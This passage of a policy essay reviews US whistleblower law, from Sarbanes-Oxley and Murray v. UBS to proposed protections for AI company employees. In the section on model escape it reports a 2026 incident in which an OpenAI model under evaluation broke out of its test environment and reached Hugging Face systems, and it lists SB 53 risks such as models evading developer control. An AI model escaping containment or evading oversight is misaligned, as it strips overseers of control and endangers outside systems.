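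An employee who tells only the chairman, as Watkins did in August 2001, therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank. She must rely on Section 806, which has a short deadline and provides only single back pay. The ruling follows the statute's wording closely, but it gives employees a strong reason to go to the SEC before they tell their company, or at the same time. This is a disadvantage for companies that would rather hear of problems first.

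### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the Swiss bank UBS about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying it was cutting jobs. In 2017 a jury found that his complaints had contributed to the dismissal and awarded him about $900,000.

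The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict in 2022. Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022) reported that the court required Murray to prove also that UBS meant to retaliate. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, ruling that an employee need prove only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, not that the employer acted out of hostility. A manager can therefore break the law by moving a whistleblower to a worse job just to keep the peace. Motive is hard to prove, so the ruling preserved much of the practical value of the Act's test.

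Murray still lost his award in February 2025, when the Second Circuit overturned the verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court rejected this definition because a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", not just be the type of thing that tends to lead to dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). The ruling also spared UBS $1.77 million in legal bills.

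The court discarded the verdict because of this difference, although a report that played a small but real part counts under either definition and UBS itself argued that the difference would not change any case. Murray contended, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), that the stricter wording would stop employees from relying on evidence such as close timing and the employer's knowledge of the report. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) said that eight other circuits had adopted the looser definition and asked the Supreme Court to restore it. The Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records. Murray was left without his damages more than thirteen years after his dismissal, despite his earlier win in the Supreme Court. Employees in New York, the centre of American finance, now face a stricter test than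 employees in much of the country.

### The record since the repairs

Outcomes at the Department of Labor have not improved much. In fiscal 2023, the latest year for which OSHA figures by statute are available, the agency completed 114 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. It upheld 2 and dismissed 73. Another 17 were settled, 12 moved to federal court, and employees withdrew the other 10.

Over the six years from 2018, OSHA upheld 9 complaints and dismissed 466. Employees won 1.9 per cent of the cases it decided, less than the 3.6 per cent that Moberly found. But settlements and upheld complaints together made up 21 per cent of all outcomes, compared with 14 per cent in Moberly's study. The mix of cases has also changed, because employees with strong claims can now go to the SEC or ask for a jury. OSHA's figures don't include what employees win by those routes.

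Fewer people now use the process. The Department handled around 250 Sarbanes-Oxley cases a year in the mid-2000s, according to OSHA (2012), and just over 100 in 2023. The whistleblower programme also shrank from 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while complaints under all its statutes rose, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. The Department's budget proposal for 2027 would move 38 of those staff to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over Sarbanes-Oxley and every other retaliation law except the one on workplace safety.

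### Do such laws bring out reports or deter fraud?

Win rates don't measure whether the law worked, because it might have deterred retaliation so well that only weak claims remained, or failed so badly that nobody bothered to report. Moberly said his data could not show whether the Act had led to more whistleblowing. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009, noted that few employees in banking or mortgage lending came forward before the 2007–2008 crisis, by which time Section 806 had been in force for five years.

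*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person alleged that they were fired, forced to resign or had their duties sharply changed. Money appeared to matter a good deal. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large. Section 806 offers no reward. Most of these frauds predate the Act, so the study is better evidence about why employees report fraud than about what Section 806 achieved.

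Jaron Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, studied companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA. For at least two years after a complaint, these companies were less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies. A complaint may therefore do some good even if the employee loses. But the complaints may not have caused the change, because a company whose accounts were bad enough to provoke one may already have been about to attract auditors and regulators.

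Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested the 2010 reforms in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some companies already faced similar state laws, with rewards for whistleblowers, because state pension funds held their shares. Using these companies as a comparison group, Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell more at companies newly exposed to such laws. This is stronger evidence of deterrence than a comparison of fraud before and after 2010, but it cannot separate the effect of rewards from that of protection against retaliation, because Congress introduced both at once.

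## Proposals to protect AI company employees, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The promise covered even criticism based on public facts, as Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

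In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". In Watkins's case, by contrast, false accounts were already illegal in 2001, but she lacked protection for reporting them.

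### What Section 806 already covers

Section 806 already covers some AI workers because it applies to listed companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Since the 2010 amendments, the section has also covered subsidiaries such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind. OpenAI was a private company in 2024, so its employees could at best have claimed protection under *Lawson*, as workers for a listed company's contractor.

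Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company only if their report concerns fraud or a securities violation. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model in a sealed environment, and an engineer tells her manager that this is false. She is reporting a possible fraud on shareholders and has a claim if the company punishes her. She has no claim if the company has told investors nothing about the environment and she reports only that it might not stay sealed.

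Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC arguing that the company's agreements violated Rule 21F-17, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI. The rule applies to private companies, but it doesn't cover warnings that are only about safety either.

### Two AI laws compared with Section 806

Grassley, who coauthored Section 806, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. The sponsors cited restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as their reason (Office of Sen. Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

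California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers the safety practices of "frontier developers", its term for companies that train the largest AI models. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a chapter on whistleblowers.

| | Section 806, as amended | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
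| Who is covered | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer in commerce | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Mail, wire, bank and securities fraud; violations of SEC rules or of federal law on shareholder fraud | Violations of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety and transparency rules |
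| To whom | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, company investigators | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with authority to act | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues with authority to act |
| Causation | Contributing factor; employer rebuts by clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same |
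| Procedure | Department of Labor, then federal court if there is no decision in 180 days | The same | Civil lawsuit; court may order temporary relief |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees | Injunctions and legal fees, on top of remedies in other state laws |
| Contract waivers | Unenforceable, including arbitration agreements | Unenforceable, including arbitration agreements | Developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report |

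The federal bill takes its procedure from Sarbanes-Oxley. It protects workers who report only to a superior, as Watkins did, and workers whose reasonable beliefs turn out to be wrong. It also adopts the airline workers' statute that supplied Section 806's test of causation.

Copying the procedure would also copy its weaknesses. The Department of Labor, which has upheld few Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, would handle the new claims too. The deadlines could also mislead workers. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, which Gitau and colleagues count in its favour. But a worker must first complain to the Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that step, relying instead on the airline statute, which allows 90 days. The bill therefore appears to restore the original limit under Section 806, which ended many claims before Congress doubled it.

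Grassley now supports much stronger remedies than he did in 2002, when he narrowed Leahy's bill. The AI bill would provide double back pay and ban forced arbitration.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act differs most from Sarbanes-Oxley in protecting reports of danger. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Under that standard, a worker can report a serious, identifiable danger without naming a law that anyone has broken.

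SB 53 also protects reports of danger, but sets the bar much higher. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
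- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI discussed an earlier draft with a similar test and gave the example of a model that offers excellent guidance on conventional explosives. An employee who reported such a model would probably have had no protection.

SB 53 improves on Sarbanes-Oxley in one respect. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to have a complaints procedure but not to reply to the people who complain. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous channel for their risk staff, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. Such a rule would have required Enron to tell its directors about Watkins's memos by the autumn, but not to show them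 to Fastow.

### A model that might escape

Sayidali and colleagues base their main example on a real incident. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the example, an engineer at a California developer foresees such an escape and warns the FBI, and the company fires her. The company has broken no law and misled no investor.

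Section 806 would not help her, since she reported no fraud. Neither would California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of legal violations.

SB 53 might protect an employee who tells the FBI about a security hole that could let an AI model escape. The law covers reports to federal authorities, and its list of risks includes a model evading its developer's control. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and she would have to be one of the company's risk staff. An engineer who maintains the test servers and notices the same hole might not qualify.

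The federal bill would protect her more reliably, because her job title does not matter and she can show that the danger is specific by naming the model, the weakness and the systems within its reach. However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to a danger. If she discovered the weakness in the morning and called the FBI that afternoon, the company would not yet have failed to respond. The same problem arises if she tells her manager first. Read literally, the bill would not cover an employee's first warning about a danger that the company did not know of.

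If AI companies had a legal duty to contain their models, an employee could report a breach of that duty as a violation. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, sought to add containment language to another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Legislating before a disaster

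Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law in finance has always come late. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and Dodd-Frank after the financial crisis, each time responding to a catastrophe that too few insiders had spoken up about. Lawmakers already know how AI companies keep their staff quiet, they write, and need not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting.

The history is accurate, and the exit agreements are good evidence of the method. But lawmakers also learn from a disaster how a cover-up works from inside, and even then Congress left subsidiaries out of Section 806, months after a fraud carried out through them. Lawmakers who act in advance have to guess more, so their law will probably need repair sooner. An early law also does not guarantee early warnings, and Section 806 drew few from the banks before the financial crisis. Fairness to the employee is a better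 reason to act early than preventing the disaster, since a person who reports a danger next year will get no help from a law passed afterwards.

### Amendments drawn from the Sarbanes-Oxley record

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed amendments to the federal bill. Koch is an author of both their paper and the August article, and runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for such laws.

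One amendment from Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including outside evaluators. Developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. If a tester told a regulator that the developer had published only the flattering results, the bill as written would forbid her own organisation to punish her. The developer could still cut off her access or ask for her removal, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A warning to the developer's safety team would not count as an internal report either, because the team does not work for her employer.

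They compare this gap to the dispute over subsidiaries and to *Lawson*. The comparison is sound as to drafting, since in each case the law based protection on who employed a person and left out people who could see the wrongdoing. They cite the 1,000 early dismissals under Section 806, but subsidiaries accounted for only a handful in Moberly's data, which weakens the comparison.

A proposed amendment would add equity to the definition of back pay, because AI companies pay their employees partly in equity. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee has not yet earned in full. If half of the engineer's pay is equity and a court leaves it out, double back pay for a year comes to $557,000, the same amount she lost. The doubling, which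 is meant to penalize the employer, would then only make up for the missing equity.

Another amendment would add a rule modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, forbidding employers to impose or maintain confidentiality agreements that bar whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold think the bill's ban on waivers solves the problem of these agreements. Gitau and colleagues disagree, because an employee who has signed a frightening agreement may keep quiet without ever learning that it is void. Their argument is stronger. The SEC acted against KBR although it knew of nobody the company had silenced, and SB 53 already forbids developers to make such contracts.

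Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They call the condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and warn that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They also write that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, which overstates the burden because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But that standard does not solve the problem of the first warning. The words do tie the report to something the employer did or neglected, but that seems a small gain for the uncertainty they would cause.

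One of the paper's further proposals would presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of their report, unless the employer proves otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this presumption might matter. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation. The presumption would make the company produce its evidence first, though it would not decide who is right.

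### The case against

The most serious objection concerns trade secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. The bill avoids most of these problems by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which would make the objection stronger.

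Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer who warned the FBI suspected no violation. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act", so her employer could argue that she lost her protection because handing over confidential test results was unlawful. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

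Critics can also call the standards vague. Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades, but only in cases from government workplaces. Bullock and Arnold expect that it will not cover fears of highly speculative future harms, which would exclude some of what worried the signers of the 2024 letter. The bill's other category is looser, covering any violation of federal law connected with the use of AI by any employer in commerce. It would protect a bank clerk who reports that her employer's lending software discriminates illegally. That may be good policy, but it extends well beyond AI developers, and employers in other industries may not be aware of it.

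On cost, Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill requires only that a company not retaliate. The record of Section 806 mostly supports them. Republicans warned in 2002 of frivolous claims, but two decades later the Department of Labor was completing just over 100 cases a year. A company can still spend heavily on a single case, as UBS did against Murray. The amendments would also expose companies to fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, and individual managers to prison terms.

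Opposition from business has been modest. Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial resistance to the federal bill by June 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, opponents of SB 53 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported it. But SB 53 consists mainly of safety and reporting duties, so their opposition is little evidence of what they thought of its whistleblower terms.

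The last objection is that states already protect these employees, but most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Sayidali and colleagues say that New York's law also covers more than legal violations. California has SB 53. A worker's rights should not depend on which state she works in, as the Senate Judiciary Committee argued after Enron. Section 806 left stronger state laws in place, and nothing in the AI bill would displace them.

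### The federal proposals in late 2026

Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still before the health and labour committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity, according to the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on PolicySoup, a bill tracker.

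In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October Cooper and Burke were still comparing that version with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the amendment is known to have become law by early December.

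The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, could leave some employees worse off. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the whistleblower section offers double back pay but covers only reports that someone has violated federal AI law. The summary mentions no protection for reports of danger, although Obernolte also sponsors the House bill that protects them.

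For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. General employment laws would still apply, but SB 53 might not, since its text excludes any application that federal law pre-empts. The engineer who warned the FBI could then lose the one statute that might have protected her, and the draft would not replace it.
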